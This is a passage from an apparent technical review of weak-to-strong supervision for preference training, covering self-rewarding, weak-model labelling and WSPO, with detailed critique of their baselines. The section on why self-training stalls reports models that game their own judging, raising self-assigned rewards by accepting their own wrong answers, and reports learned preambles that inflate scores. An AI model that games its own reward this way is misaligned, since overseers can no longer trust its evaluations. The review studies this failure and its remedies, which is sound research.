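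With Llama 3 70B, training on labels found this way gave better predictions of which answers people find helpful and harmless than training on labels from individual human annotators. The test labels were majority votes of four people. Asking base models directly worked far worse, and even with a carefully tuned prompt, their accuracy across three benchmarks was often no better than guessing. A model can evidently represent human preferences well and still judge answers poorly when prompted. A weak-to-strong paper that tries only a simple judging prompt may therefore underestimate what its strong model could do alone.

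In the largest experiment, Wen and colleagues trained two chat assistants based on Claude 4 Sonnet. For the first, they labeled 5,000 preference pairs with a version of ICM, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it for reinforcement learning. The second learned from a reward model trained on the human labels that Anthropic uses in production. The two scored about the same on average, with the first ahead on chat and safety and behind on math and coding. The scores came from Anthropic's reward model for Claude 4 Opus, so users might rank the assistants differently.

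This experiment had no weak supervisor, so it doesn't measure the gain from weak supervision. But it shows that a strong model's own labels can match good human labels, so beating human labels is little evidence that a student needed its supervisor.

ICM fails on preferences the model has no reason to guess, which Wen and colleagues call concepts that are not salient. They built pairs of poems in which the preferred one always contained the word "sun", and asked only which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory that would explain this result. It treats the search for coherent labels as a way of favoring judgments that are likely given what the model learned in pretraining, so an arbitrary preference for poems containing "sun" would have no advantage over any other rule. The paper also calls the full pipeline semi-supervised,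 because only the search uses no labels.

A weak supervisor is clearly useful in the sun-poem case, because it can learn the rule from gold labels and pass it on to the strong model. The same would be true of a company's house style or an unusual safety policy. For such preferences, a strong-only baseline without labels would be too easy to beat, so the strong model needs the gold labels too.

### Why self-training stalls or makes things worse

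Several of these teams found that the gains stopped. Chen and colleagues saw no improvement after three rounds. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the ordinary self-rewarding loop scored 28.2% on Arena-Hard after three rounds and 27.3% after four. The drop is small enough to be noise, but there is no sign of further progress.

One cause is that the model makes the same mistakes when judging answers as when writing them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) points out that the answers a model produces most easily may also be the ones it is most overconfident about. When the same parameters write and judge the answers, training can raise the reward by improving the answers or by making the judging more lenient. Without safeguards, the paper's model lost about 19 points over 400 training steps on IFEval, the program-scored test of instruction following. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026),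 the self-assigned reward kept rising while accuracy on reasoning problems collapsed, because the model had learned to write wrong answers that it would accept. Stopping early avoided the collapse but left the weakness in place. Including correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. Both experiments used reinforcement learning, which continuously updates the model against its own verdicts, so a few rounds of DPO may be less prone to this problem.

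*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) notes that existing self-rewarding methods work worse on math. Shared mistakes also help explain this weakness, because a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot spot the error in its solution either. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the scarcity of math in their seed prompts also kept their own math gains small.

Differences between scores also shrink as training goes on. In the Meta-Rewarding experiment, the meta-judge preferred the grading with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. The judge learned to give higher scores, and its average on a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. With scores this close to the maximum, small random differences more often decide which answer is chosen, and DPO treats the resulting pairs as real preferences.

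The easiest fault to see is that answers grow longer. If the judge is even slightly biased toward long answers, each round of training makes them longer, so the next round's candidates are longer too. In Chen and colleagues' first round, chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters longer than rejected ones before the length penalty and 21 characters shorter after it.

One round of self-rewarding may also fail because the starting model gives the best response too little probability. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) measures this with the average of $1/\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$, where $\pi_0(y^*\mid x)$ is the starting model's probability of giving the best response. This average is about $M$ if the model spreads its probability almost evenly over $M$ responses. The paper proves that when the average is as large as the number of training samples, no self-rewarding algorithm can reliably improve the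 model in one round. Repeating the process makes the result depend less on the starting model, so one failed round is weak evidence that the strong model could not have improved alone.

### Stress tests and remedies

*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* tests how easily the self-rewarding loop breaks when only the training prompts change. It uses four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, with GPT-5 as the trusted judge. One test began training with the prompts on which the model's verdicts disagreed most with GPT-5's. The other added short preambles to the prompts. These preambles, which a second model had learned to write, raised the scores the model being trained gave its own answers without improving the answers.

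After three rounds of self-rewarding with ordinary prompts, the share of Llama 3.2 3B's answers to safety questions that GPT-5 accepted fell from 88.6% to 45.4%. It fell to 39.9% with reordered prompts and to 32.1% with preambles, so most of this model's decline came from self-rewarding itself. The three larger models improved with ordinary prompts, and tampering with the prompts had a much larger effect on them. Llama 3.1 8B, for example, rose from 89.9% to 92.2% with ordinary prompts but fell to 74.5% with reordered ones.

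The team corrupted or corrected some of the models' verdicts to find out how accurate the judge has to be. Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts on its own answers initially agreed with GPT-5's 84.8% of the time, and the model improved. It barely improved when agreement was lowered to 80.6%, and at 72.1% it lost 13.3 points over three rounds. Llama 3.2 3B started at 71.8% agreement and got worse, but it improved for a round or two when enough of its verdicts were corrected.

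These thresholds don't transfer to other tasks. GPT-5 rated 89.9% of Llama 3.1 8B's first answers acceptable, so a judge that called every answer safe would have agreed with GPT-5 more often than the actual judge did. Such a judge would be useless for preference training because it could never rank one answer above another. Accuracy on pairs of answers is therefore more informative for this purpose than agreement on single answers.

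The most useful control froze the judge at its starting checkpoint while the writer kept training. At 72.1% initial agreement, the first update hurt both versions equally. By the third round, the normal loop had lost another 12.8 points, while the version with the frozen judge had lost another 0.1. Most of the later harm came from the judge getting worse, and the faulty labels alone caused little further harm after the first update.

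The paper's remedy keeps a single model but limits how much training can change its judging. At the start of each round, the method finds which parameter changes would most affect the model's verdicts on 16 sample answers, then halves the part of each training update that lies in those directions. This raised Llama 3.2 3B's final score in the normal run from 45.4% to 84.4%, still below its starting 88.6%. It lowered the other three models' scores by 0.2 to 0.3 points and added about 2.4% to the running time.

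Freezing the judge is simpler than the paper's remedy and did about as well. With reordered prompts, Llama 3.1 8B finished at 87.7% with a frozen judge and 85.2% with the remedy, while Qwen 2.5 7B finished at 79.4% and 81.7%, respectively. In a normal run of Llama 3.1 8B, the frozen judge finished only 0.7 points below the ordinary loop. According to the paper, its figures do not establish statistical significance, so small differences between the two remedies mean little.

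### What a competent self-rewarding baseline needs

The judge needs attention first because most of the failures above begin there. As with best-of-n, the strong model should train as a judge on the weak supervisor's gold labels. Before the loop starts, the researchers can hold back some of those labels or collect a few more, and check the judge on pairs of the student's own answers. In the fragility experiments, 32 trusted labels were enough to tell a healthy run from a damaged one. Estimated agreement averaged 90.5% and 73.3% respectively, with standard deviations of 3 to 4 points. If the judge does badly, freezing a copy of it or mixing a few correct answers into training may rescue the baseline, and the paper should report these attempts.

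The number of candidates determines how different the two answers in a pair can be. By the counting argument for best-of-n, a perfect judge's favorite among $n$ answers has an average quality rank of $n/(n+1)$, and its least favorite has $1/(n+1)$. The gap between them is

$$\frac{n-1}{n+1}$$

or 0.33 for two answers, 0.60 for the four that Yuan and colleagues used, 0.75 for seven and 0.88 for sixteen. A baseline with only two candidates gives DPO much less contrast to learn from. With a poor judge, though, extra candidates can do harm, as in best-of-n, so the number is worth tuning on development prompts.

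A stopping rule is necessary because later rounds can undo earlier gains. The simplest rule is to fix the number of rounds in advance, perhaps at three. Another is to stop when the model gets worse on held-out gold labels. The decision to stop should not depend on the test benchmark. Chen and colleagues chose $\beta$ by AlpacaEval 2.0 score for every method they compared, which treats the methods equally but somewhat inflates all the scores.

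The weak-to-strong and self-rewarding runs also have to start from the same checkpoint. Published results can't replace a missing baseline, since Llama 3 8B Instruct had extensive preference training before its first round of self-rewarding and the fine-tuned Llama 2 70B had none. Judge training itself changes the checkpoint, and it raised Llama 3 8B Instruct's AlpacaEval 2.0 score from 22.9% to 25.5% before any self-rewarding. The weak-to-strong student should either start from the judge-trained checkpoint or also be compared with a baseline that adds only judge training to the original checkpoint.

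## Weak models that label pairs of responses

When a weak model only labels pairs, the strong student trains on the same prompts and responses regardless of who labels them. This makes it easy to set up a baseline in which the strong model labels the pairs itself, but published experiments mostly compare weak labels with human labels.

### From gold labels to a trained student

*Your Weak LLM Is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (Tao and Li, 2024) describes the pipeline that later work builds on. The pipeline starts with response pairs, only some of which have gold labels.

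1. A small model goes through SFT on the chosen responses in the gold-labeled part, then through DPO on the gold-labeled pairs.
2. The small model's implicit reward gives a score to both responses in each remaining pair. The response with the higher score becomes the chosen one.
3. The strong model goes through SFT on the responses the small model chose, then through DPO on the pairs it labeled.

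The small model in the main experiments was OPT-125M, an open model from Meta with 125 million parameters. The pairs came from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of conversations in which crowd workers marked the more helpful and harmless of two responses. For comparison, Tao and Li trained the same students on the same pairs with the crowd workers' labels. An outside reward model built on Mistral 7B then scored each student's answers to test prompts.

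OPT-1.3B scored about 2.2 before any training, 4.63 after training on human labels and 4.84 after training on the small model's labels. Mistral 7B, another student, scored 7.19 with human labels and 7.90 with weak ones. Two other small supervisors gave similar results. Weak labels beat human labels in five of the six combinations of supervisor and student, and also on a summarization dataset. With the gold-labeled share reduced to one sixteenth, or about 6,000 pairs, the student still performed close to the one trained on human labels.

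The lead over human labels is small, though. Tao and Li repeated the OPT-1.3B experiment with five other random splits of the data, and the averages were 4.81 and 4.67, with reported variances of 0.12 and 0.14. If the runs are independent, the difference of 0.14 has a standard error of about 0.23. GPT-4 also compared the two kinds of student directly on 100 prompts, and the win rate was close to 50% for all five students tested. These results are better evidence that weak labels can match these human labels than that they can beat them.

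### Where the small model and the annotators disagree

OPT-125M agreed with the crowd workers on 60.6% of the pairs. On the rest, the outside reward model agreed with the crowd workers 55.7% of the time and with OPT-125M 44.3% of the time. Tao and Li emphasize that 44.3% is nearly half, which they take to show how unreliable the human labels are. But by the reward model's standard, the human labels were still about 4.5 percentage points more accurate over all pairs, so better labels can't explain why the students trained on weak labels scored higher.

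Many of the disputed pairs are close to a toss-up. Tao and Li asked GPT-4 to judge each of 100 disputed pairs ten times, and on average 66% of its verdicts on a pair matched its majority verdict. Choosing at random would give 62% on average. On pairs where the small model and the humans agreed, the average was 84%.

Further runs with OPT-1.3B tested which pairs and labels mattered. In some, the researchers randomly flipped human labels to match the small model's error rate.

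| Training pairs and labels | Agreement with humans | Reward score |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs, human labels | 100% | 4.63 |
| All pairs, small model's labels | 60.6% | 4.84 |
| All pairs, human labels with 39.4% flipped at random | 60.6% | 3.91 |
| Only pairs where the small model and humans agree | 100% | 4.78 |
| A random sample of the same size, human labels | 100% | 4.57 |
| Only pairs where they disagree, small model's labels | 0% | 4.01 |
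| A random sample of the same size, flipped human labels | 0% | 1.53 |

The small model's errors did much less damage than random ones because they fell mostly on close pairs. The runs that scored 4.78 and 4.57 both used only human-approved labels and the same number of pairs, and differed only in which pairs they used. The 0.21 difference is as large as the lead of weak labels over human labels. So the small model may have helped by identifying which human labels were worth learning from, although a difference of this size could also be noise.

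The student trained only on disputed pairs still improved from 2.2 to 4.01, even though the responses it was trained to prefer scored slightly lower on average than the ones it was trained to avoid. SFT probably accounts for much of that improvement. In a separate test that used all the weak labels, DPO reached 3.83 without SFT and 4.84 with it. Some of the apparent gain from preference learning is the base model learning to write like an assistant, which it could do without a weak supervisor.

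### Weighting pairs by confidence

Afzali and colleagues keep the pipeline but change both the labeler and the loss. They replace the small model's output layer with one that gives each response a single score, and train it with the Bradley–Terry model to score the preferred response higher. Their method, Confidence-Weighted Preference Optimization (CW-PO), then multiplies the student's loss on each pair by

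$$C = 2\big(\sigma(s_w-s_l)-0.5\big)$$

where $s_w$ and $s_l$ are the small model's scores for the response it chose and the one it rejected. The logistic function turns their difference into a probability $p$ that the choice is right, so the weight is $2p-1$. A pair at 50% counts for nothing, one at 75% counts half, and one at 95% counts 0.9.

This is close to training on soft labels, where the student learns to match the probability $p$ instead of a yes-or-no label, as in the experiments of Le and colleagues. Let $m$ be the difference between the student's implicit rewards for the two responses. The slopes of the two losses with respect to $m$ are

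$$\text{weighted: } (2p-1)\big(\sigma(m)-1\big),\qquad \text{soft labels: } \sigma(m)-p$$

At the start of DPO, $m=0$ and both slopes equal $\tfrac12-p$. Later, soft labels stop raising the student's confidence once it matches the supervisor's, while the weighted loss keeps raising it. Afzali and colleagues compare several weighting formulas but not soft labels, so it isn't clear how much their weighting adds over training on the supervisor's probabilities directly.

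The main experiments used 30% of each dataset to train the small model and the other 70% to train the student. OPT-125M supervised OPT models, and Qwen2.5-0.5B supervised larger Qwen2.5 models. Besides HH-RLHF, the datasets were TL;DR, which pairs summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback, whose "human" labels come from GPT-4's ratings. The table gives the share of test prompts on which a reward model scored the trained student's response above an SFT checkpoint's, averaged over the three datasets. IPO is a variant of DPO designed to reduce overfitting, and rDPO corrects for an assumed rate of wrong labels, here 10%.

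| Student and loss | Human labels | Plain weak labels | Confidence-weighted weak labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B, DPO | 58.4 | 57.9 | 60.3 |
| OPT-13B, IPO | 58.3 | 57.9 | 61.5 |
| OPT-13B, rDPO | 56.3 | 55.5 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, DPO | 73.7 | 74.8 | 75.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, IPO | 74.6 | 73.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, rDPO | 73.5 | 74.6 | 77.3 |
| Mean | 65.8 | 65.7 | 69.1 |

Plain weak labels, made with Tao and Li's method, tied with human labels. CW-PO was about 3.3 points ahead of both. The paper gives these leads as 5% and 5.2%, which are relative gains. Every figure comes from a single training run, but CW-PO beat human labels in 17 of the 18 combinations of dataset, student and loss, and win rates judged by GPT-4 show a similar average lead.

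The advantage shrinks as the Qwen students grow. The next table shows how many points CW-PO with DPO gained over human labels.

| Student | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +9.9 | +8.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | +7.3 | +7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | +4.1 | +3.2 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | +1.8 | +1.8 |
| OPT-1.3B | −1.6 | +5.8 |
| OPT-2.7B | +5.2 | +6.5 |
| OPT-6.7B | +11.5 | +0.2 |
| OPT-13B | +4.4 | −0.4 |

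The OPT results on HH-RLHF don't follow this pattern. Afzali and colleagues point out that a larger model starts from a better SFT checkpoint and has less room to improve. But the trend is still discouraging for weak-to-strong training, which is supposed to work when the student is much stronger than its supervisor.

It is also hard to tell how much the weighting itself contributes, because CW-PO both weights the labels and uses a better labeler than the plain weak-label method in the main table. Afzali and colleagues' labeler agreed with human labels 64.8% of the time on average, compared with 54.9% for their version of Tao and Li's labeler. With OPT-125M on HH-RLHF, that version agreed 52.1% of the time, well below the 60.6% in the original paper, so Tao and Li's method may be weaker in this comparison than it was originally.

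A fairer test of the weighting compares the better labeler with and without weights. For Qwen2.5-7B, the unweighted labels averaged 60.8% over the helpful, harmless and combined versions of HH-RLHF, and CW-PO averaged 72.7%. Another weighting, under which no pair can count more than twice as much as any other, averaged 69.4%, and such a mild change seems unlikely to add almost nine points to the unweighted result.

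The baselines are another reason for caution, because the paper gives two different scores for each student trained on human labels from HH-RLHF. Qwen2.5-7B scores 61.8% in one table and 71.1% in another, and OPT-1.3B scores 64.4% and 71.5%. The paper doesn't explain these differences, which are at least twice CW-PO's average lead. For OPT-1.3B, CW-PO's 69.9% falls between the two human-label scores, so whether it beats human labels depends on which table is used.

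### Why weak labels might beat human labels

One possible reason is noise in the human labels. Afzali and colleagues give an example from HH-RLHF in which both responses are "You're welcome," so the annotator's choice between them carries no information.

Easier pairs are another likely cause. When Afzali and colleagues kept only the 30% of pairs on which the small model was most confident, students averaged 70.0% for OPT-1.3B and 66.9% for Qwen2.5-7B, against 65.7% and 60.4% with human labels on all pairs. They did not train on human labels for that 30%, or apply the small model's weights to human labels. Either run would show whether the small model labels pairs better than the annotators or only finds the clear cases. In the strong-only version, the strong model would choose the clear cases itself.

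The SFT stage further complicates the comparison, because each student first learns to imitate the responses its labeler chose. In Tao and Li's data, the small model's choices scored lower on average than the annotators' choices (5.63 versus 5.77). Still, students trained on the small model's labels led those trained on the annotators' labels by 0.21 with SFT and only 0.06 without it, so SFT might matter for some other reason, such as a more uniform style in the small model's choices.

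For CW-PO, the different SFT checkpoints may also distort the score. Afzali and colleagues describe the score as improvement over "a model's SFT baseline", which suggests but doesn't state that they compare each run with its own checkpoint. A direct comparison of Qwen2.5-7B students avoids this problem. The student trained with CW-PO got a higher reward than the one trained on human labels on more than half of the test prompts in each of four datasets, so the choice of checkpoint can't explain all of that student's lead.

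On HH-RLHF, the plain weak labels agreed with human labels only about 52% of the time, which is close to random. Yet averaged over the four student sizes, the students trained on them scored slightly higher than those trained on human labels, by 1.3 points for OPT and 0.8 for Qwen. Either the weak labels favored something that the reward model scores highly and the annotators didn't reward, or the score hardly depends on the labels. Training a student on random labels would help to distinguish these explanations. Random errors did lower the score in Tao and Li's experiments, so labels mattered there.

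Other work finds that human labels do clearly better than weak ones. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF with labels from Qwen2.5-0.5B. The student's win rate, judged by GPT-4o, was 61.5% with plain weak labels and 67.0% with gold (human) labels. With the same two model sizes and the same part of HH-RLHF, Afzali and colleagues report 66.9% for unweighted weak labels and 65.1% for human labels. The two papers share two authors but use different evaluations and training setups, which is apparently enough to reverse the ranking.

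### The strong model as labeler

One can test the strong model as a labeler by having it label the pairs from a prompt alone, or by first training it to label on the gold labels that the weak supervisor had.

Tao and Li ran the second check for one small student, although they present it as a test of supervisor size. They trained OPT-1.3B on labels from OPT-125M, from another OPT-1.3B and from Llama 3 8B, each of which had been trained on the gold labels. The three resulting students scored about the same, so the supervision gain for this student was close to zero. The exact differences are unavailable because the results appear only in a chart. OPT-125M's advantage was that it took less compute to train and run.

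Neither paper includes such a control for the larger students, which have 7 to 14 billion parameters. Afzali and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes as labelers, and found that average agreement with human labels rose from 62.5% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model to 65.7% for the 7-billion-parameter one. However, they did not train a student on the 7-billion-parameter model's labels. Agreement wouldn't predict well how such a student would do, since students did well with labels that agreed with human labels only 52% of the time.

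Neither paper has the student label the pairs from a prompt alone. The closest test is in Tao and Li, where GPT-4 labeled pairs for OPT-1.3B without training on the gold labels. In some cases, OPT-125M's labels gave better results than GPT-4's, perhaps only because GPT-4 lacked that training.

Model size seems to matter little for this task once a model has trained on gold labels. Le and colleagues' results imply that a strong reward model trained on gold labels was more accurate than the weak supervisor by anywhere from less than 0.1 points to 5.3 points. The gap was under 2.5 points in half of the 12 combinations of model family and dataset. A supervisor that predicts preferences almost as well as the strong model could is a poor stand-in for a person who can't follow what the model is doing. With so small a gap, it would also make sense for the two models' labels to be interchangeable,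 as they were for OPT-1.3B.

### Gold-label information passed on through a weak model

A student trained on weak labels learns indirectly from the gold labels used to train the weak model. Afzali and colleagues show this by varying the mix of gold labels while keeping the student's pairs half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. When the weak model trained on 80% helpfulness labels instead of 50%, the student's helpfulness score rose from 63.6% to 67.1%, and its harmlessness score fell from 60.5% to 56.1%.

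Errors in the gold labels can also reach the student. In another experiment, the small model trained on helpfulness labels mixed with harmlessness labels that the researchers had flipped to favor harmful responses. As the flipped share rose from 5% to 20%, the CW-PO student's harmlessness score fell from 69.3% to 65.1%, compared with a fall from 70.1% to 62.2% with plain weak labels. The weighting limited the damage somewhat, but a weak model that has learned the wrong preference can still give wrong labels with high confidence.

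Separating the weak model's contribution from that of the gold labels requires both the weak and the strong model to label the same pairs before and after training on gold labels. If this training improves the strong model's labels as much as the weak model's, the weak model only passed on the annotators' preferences with less compute.

These extra runs wouldn't need many gold labels. OPT-125M agreed with human labels 60.4% of the time after training on a tenth of the data, 64.8% after training on three tenths, and 64.9% after training on half. A larger labeler might make better use of the additional labels, which would be a reason to train the strong model on them directly.

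### Unfamiliar prompts and responses

In most of these experiments, the weak supervisor labels pairs from the dataset it trained on. Jeon and colleagues made this harder by training the supervisors on one kind of preference and having them label another. Their method, Robust Adaptive Weighting (RAVEN), uses several small models, which in the preference experiments were three copies of Qwen2.5-0.5B. In the basic version, the student starts with examples on which all the supervisors agree. It then trains on a weighted average of their predictions and, as it learns, shifts weight toward the supervisor whose predictions best fit its own.

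| Supervisors' training data → student's data | Weak model itself | Plain weak labels | Average of three supervisors | RAVEN | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness → harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.4 | 62.7 | 64.0 | 67.0 |
| Summaries → human-like replies | 57.5 | 67.9 | 68.1 | 70.4 | 83.0 |
| Harmlessness → harmlessness | 59.8 | 61.5 | 61.4 | 63.6 | 67.0 |

RAVEN improved on a simple average by 1.3 to 2.3 points but stayed well below gold labels, especially on human-like replies. Learning to judge summaries probably does little to help a supervisor recognize what makes a reply sound human. The change from helpfulness to harmlessness doesn't seem to have hurt performance, but that student had three times as many training pairs as the one in the last row, which may hide a loss. RAVEN also uses the student's judgments to help decide which supervisor to rely on. None of the preference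 experiments had the student label the pairs itself, so we can't tell how much of the gain its judgments alone could have produced.

Le and colleagues instead tested the student on unfamiliar data. They trained reward models on one dataset about helpfulness or harmlessness and measured their accuracy on others in the same category, averaging over three random seeds. Good results on the original dataset did not always carry over to the others. A Llama 3.1 8B student trained on UltraFeedback beat its supervisor by 1.7 points on that dataset but by only 0.6 on the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. In three of the 12 combinations, the student trained on plain weak labels was less accurate than its supervisor even on the original dataset.

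On new datasets, students trained on plain weak labels fell an average of 6.4 points short of the gold-label ceiling. Le and colleagues attribute only about 1.2 of those points to weak supervision, since the other 5.2 remain even when the strong model trains on gold labels from the original dataset. A penalty that kept the student's internal representations close to those of the pretrained model reduced the loss from weak labels to 0.2 points. The pretrained model therefore contains information about preferences that ordinary training on weak labels can damage.

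In another method in the study, the strong model wrote reasons based on stated principles, and the weak model then picked the label. Students trained this way were on average 8.7 points below the gold-label ceiling on their original dataset, compared with 1.0 for students trained on plain weak labels. The weak model still made the final choice, so this result doesn't show that the strong model is a poor labeler.

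The weak supervisor does worst when the student writes the responses, as it would in self-rewarding. Afzali and colleagues had Qwen2.5-3B sample new pairs throughout training while a small model labeled them. When the judge was Qwen2.5-0.5B trained on the HH-RLHF gold labels, CW-PO scored 55.1%, below both figures the paper gives for the same student and method on fixed pairs (61.3% and 73.3%). With a ready-made reward model of about the same size as the judge, ordinary DPO on new pairs reached 85.3%, so the weak supervisor's size doesn't seem to be the problem. Afzali and colleagues attribute the low score to the difference between the student's responses and those the supervisor trained on. This suggests that a supervisor needs some gold labels on the student's own responses before it can replace the student as judge.

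## Weak models whose change in training serves as the reward

The change in a small model's probabilities during training is an implicit reward that can score any text. A strong student can copy this change or use it as a guide while generating text, and the small model can use it to produce better training examples. The closest comparison that uses only a strong model replaces this reward with the change in that model's own probabilities.

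### Copying and amplifying the change

Zhu and colleagues call their method Weak-to-Strong Preference Optimization (WSPO). They train a small model with DPO and keep its checkpoints from before and after. They then give the strong student one response at a time and train it with a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WSPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\left(\gamma\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{after}}(y\mid x)}{\pi^{\text{weak}}_{\text{before}}(y\mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

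Here $|y|$ is the length of the response in tokens. The loss is zero when the student's log-ratio is $1/\gamma$ times the weak model's. If DPO made a response twice as likely under the weak model, the student's target is to make it twice as likely at $\gamma=1$, four times as likely at $\gamma=0.5$, and 1,024 times as likely at $\gamma=0.1$, the value in the main experiments. Decreases in likelihood are amplified in the same way.

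The student can't reach such targets on every response, because its probabilities have to add up to 1. The exact solution includes a normalizer, which cancels in DPO but not in WSPO, because WSPO uses single responses instead of pairs. Zhu and colleagues leave it out, arguing that it will be close to 1. If both models start from the same distribution, it is exactly 1 at $\gamma=1$. At $\gamma=0.1$ it becomes the average tenth power of the weak model's probability ratio, which is above 1 whenever the weak model has changed and can be very large. So $\gamma$ controls how hard the loss pushes the student, but the student may change much less than the formula suggests.

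The method does not require ranked training responses. Zhu and colleagues normally used the chosen responses from a preference dataset, which raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard from 34.4% to 45.2%, with Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. Using the rejected responses instead still raised the score to 40.3%.

### Results on Qwen2 and Llama 3.1

In the main experiments, Qwen2-1.5B supervised Qwen2-7B, and Llama 3.2 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B. The preference data came from UltraFeedback. The base model first went through SFT on general chat data, while the two Instruct models were used as released. GPT-4o mini judged the answers, and the AlpacaEval figures are length-controlled.

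| Strong model | Benchmark | Start | DPO | WSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B-Base | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 11.5 | 14.1 | 26.8 |
| | Arena-Hard | 5.3 | 10.7 | 29.0 |
| | MT-Bench | 5.86 | 6.70 | 7.00 |
| Qwen2-7B-Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 30.7 | 32.1 | 47.0 |
| | Arena-Hard | 39.7 | 39.3 | 49.6 |
| | MT-Bench | 7.19 | 7.26 | 7.33 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | AlpacaEval 2.0 | 37.2 | 42.8 | 45.6 |
| | Arena-Hard | 48.3 | 48.2 | 57.2 |
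| | MT-Bench | 6.68 | 6.96 | 7.11 |

On Arena-Hard, WSPO beats DPO on the strong model by 9 to 18 points. Longer answers may account for some of this. Before preference training, Qwen2-7B-Base's raw AlpacaEval win rate was only about half its length-controlled rate, which suggests its answers were short. After WSPO, the two rates were equal. The length-controlled rate also more than doubled, so length can't explain all of the gain.

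The small models themselves hardly improved. DPO took the 1.5B base model from 0.9% to 2.6% on Arena-Hard and the Instruct version from 2.4% to 4.0%, while Llama 3.2 1B fell from 12.6% to 11.2%. A 0.5B Qwen2 model that had gained nothing from DPO still raised Qwen2-7B-Instruct to 45.0%. Perhaps a small model can learn which answers are better without learning to write them, or perhaps some of the strong model's gain doesn't depend on what the small model learned. Shuffling the small model's log-ratios among the training responses could test the second possibility, but Zhu and colleagues report no such run.

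WSPO's gains do not come mainly from imitating good text, at least on the human-labeled HH-RLHF conversations. SFT on the chosen responses gave Qwen2-7B a win rate of 38.8% against the dataset's own preferred answers, and further training with WSPO on the same responses raised it to 61.8%. DPO on the strong model reached 57.8%, but the reported spreads are 2 to 3 points, so WSPO's 4-point lead is not decisive.

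The method helped much less when the change being copied included SFT. Zhu and colleagues used the difference between the 1.5B base model and its Instruct version directly on a base model, and the Arena-Hard score rose only from 7.7% to 9.3%. They conclude that the strong model first needs the knowledge it gets from its own SFT.

### The strong model's own change as the reward

The most informative experiment on the supervision gain is in an appendix titled "When the weak model is not weak". Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2-7B-Base with DPO, then went back to its SFT checkpoint and trained that with WSPO, using the 7B model's own change from DPO as the target. The scores below are Arena-Hard win rates judged by Qwen2.5-72B. The last row shows the ordinary method, which uses the 1.5B model's change instead.

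| Training of Qwen2-7B-Base | Win rate |
|---|---|
| SFT | 4.7 |
| DPO | 11.2 |
| Own change, $\gamma=1$ | 10.9 |
| Own change, $\gamma=0.5$ | 14.9 |
| Own change, $\gamma=0.1$ | 15.3 |
| Weak model's change, $\gamma=0.1$ | 27.7 |

The reported gain over SFT is 23.0 points. When the strong model's own change in training served as the reward, it gained 10.6 points, or 46% as much. Ordinary DPO accounts for 6.5 of those 10.6 points and amplification for the other 4.1. The remaining 12.4 of the 23.0 points are the supervision gain against this baseline.

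Different test prompts would probably not remove the gap between 15.3% and 27.7%, because its standard error with 500 prompts is roughly 2.6 points if the errors are independent. But each figure seems to come from a single training run, so the variation between runs is unknown.

At $\gamma=1$ the student should reproduce the DPO model, and it nearly does. The results below 1 are more surprising, because in theory amplifying a model's own change is the same as running DPO with a smaller $\beta$. Setting $\gamma$ to 0.1 has the same effect on the ideal solution as dividing $\beta$ by ten. Yet Zhu and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ down to 0.05, and the DPO model they kept scored only 11.2%. Some of WSPO's advantage over DPO therefore comes from a different way of training on the same preferences, which needs no weak model.

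The source of the other 12.4 points is less clear, because the last two rows may differ in more than the size of the model that supplied the change.

The two changes may differ in size. A log-ratio depends on the $\beta$ used in the DPO run that produced it, and Zhu and colleagues don't give the values for the two base models. If the small model had the lower $\beta$, its change could be several times as large, and the same $\gamma$ would push the student much harder. But the own-change score hardly rose between $\gamma=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.1$, so a stronger push alone probably wouldn't close the gap.

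Memorization is another possibility. WSPO reuses responses from the DPO dataset, so a model's log-ratios on them partly reflect how well it has memorized them. A 7B model can memorize more than a 1.5B one, which could make its change in training a worse guide to quality. Running DPO on half of the pairs and WSPO on the other half would show whether this matters. Zhu and colleagues say they cannot explain why a stronger model amplifies what a weaker one has learned.

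Zhu and colleagues ran the own-change control on one other model, Llama 3 8B Instruct, using SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. SimPO raised the win rate from 38.9% to 52.2%, and copying the model's own change at $\gamma=1$ raised it to 53.8%. The model therefore gained 14.9 points without a weak supervisor, but they did not report a run with a weak model's change for comparison. On Qwen2-7B-Instruct and Llama 3.1 8B, they tested a weak model's change but not the model's own. The 46% figure therefore applies to only one model on one benchmark.

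Even there, the supervision gain as defined at the start is at most 12.4 points, because the experiment includes neither self-rewarding nor distilled best-of-n. If either scored above 15.3%, the gain would shrink.

### A strong judge behind the weak supervisor

UltraFeedback's labels come from GPT-4, so the 1.5B model in these experiments learns GPT-4's preferences and passes them on to a 7B student. This differs considerably from the original analogy, in which a person can't judge the strong model's work. GPT-4 was well able to judge these responses, and the small model only had to learn from its labels.

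GPT-4's labels can't explain the 12.4-point gap, because the strong model's own change came from the same dataset. They do affect the 23.0-point gain over SFT, because the SFT checkpoint wasn't trained on preference labels. Crowd workers made the labels in the HH-RLHF experiment, so GPT-4's labels don't affect that comparison, but the experiment has no run that uses the strong model's own change as the reward.

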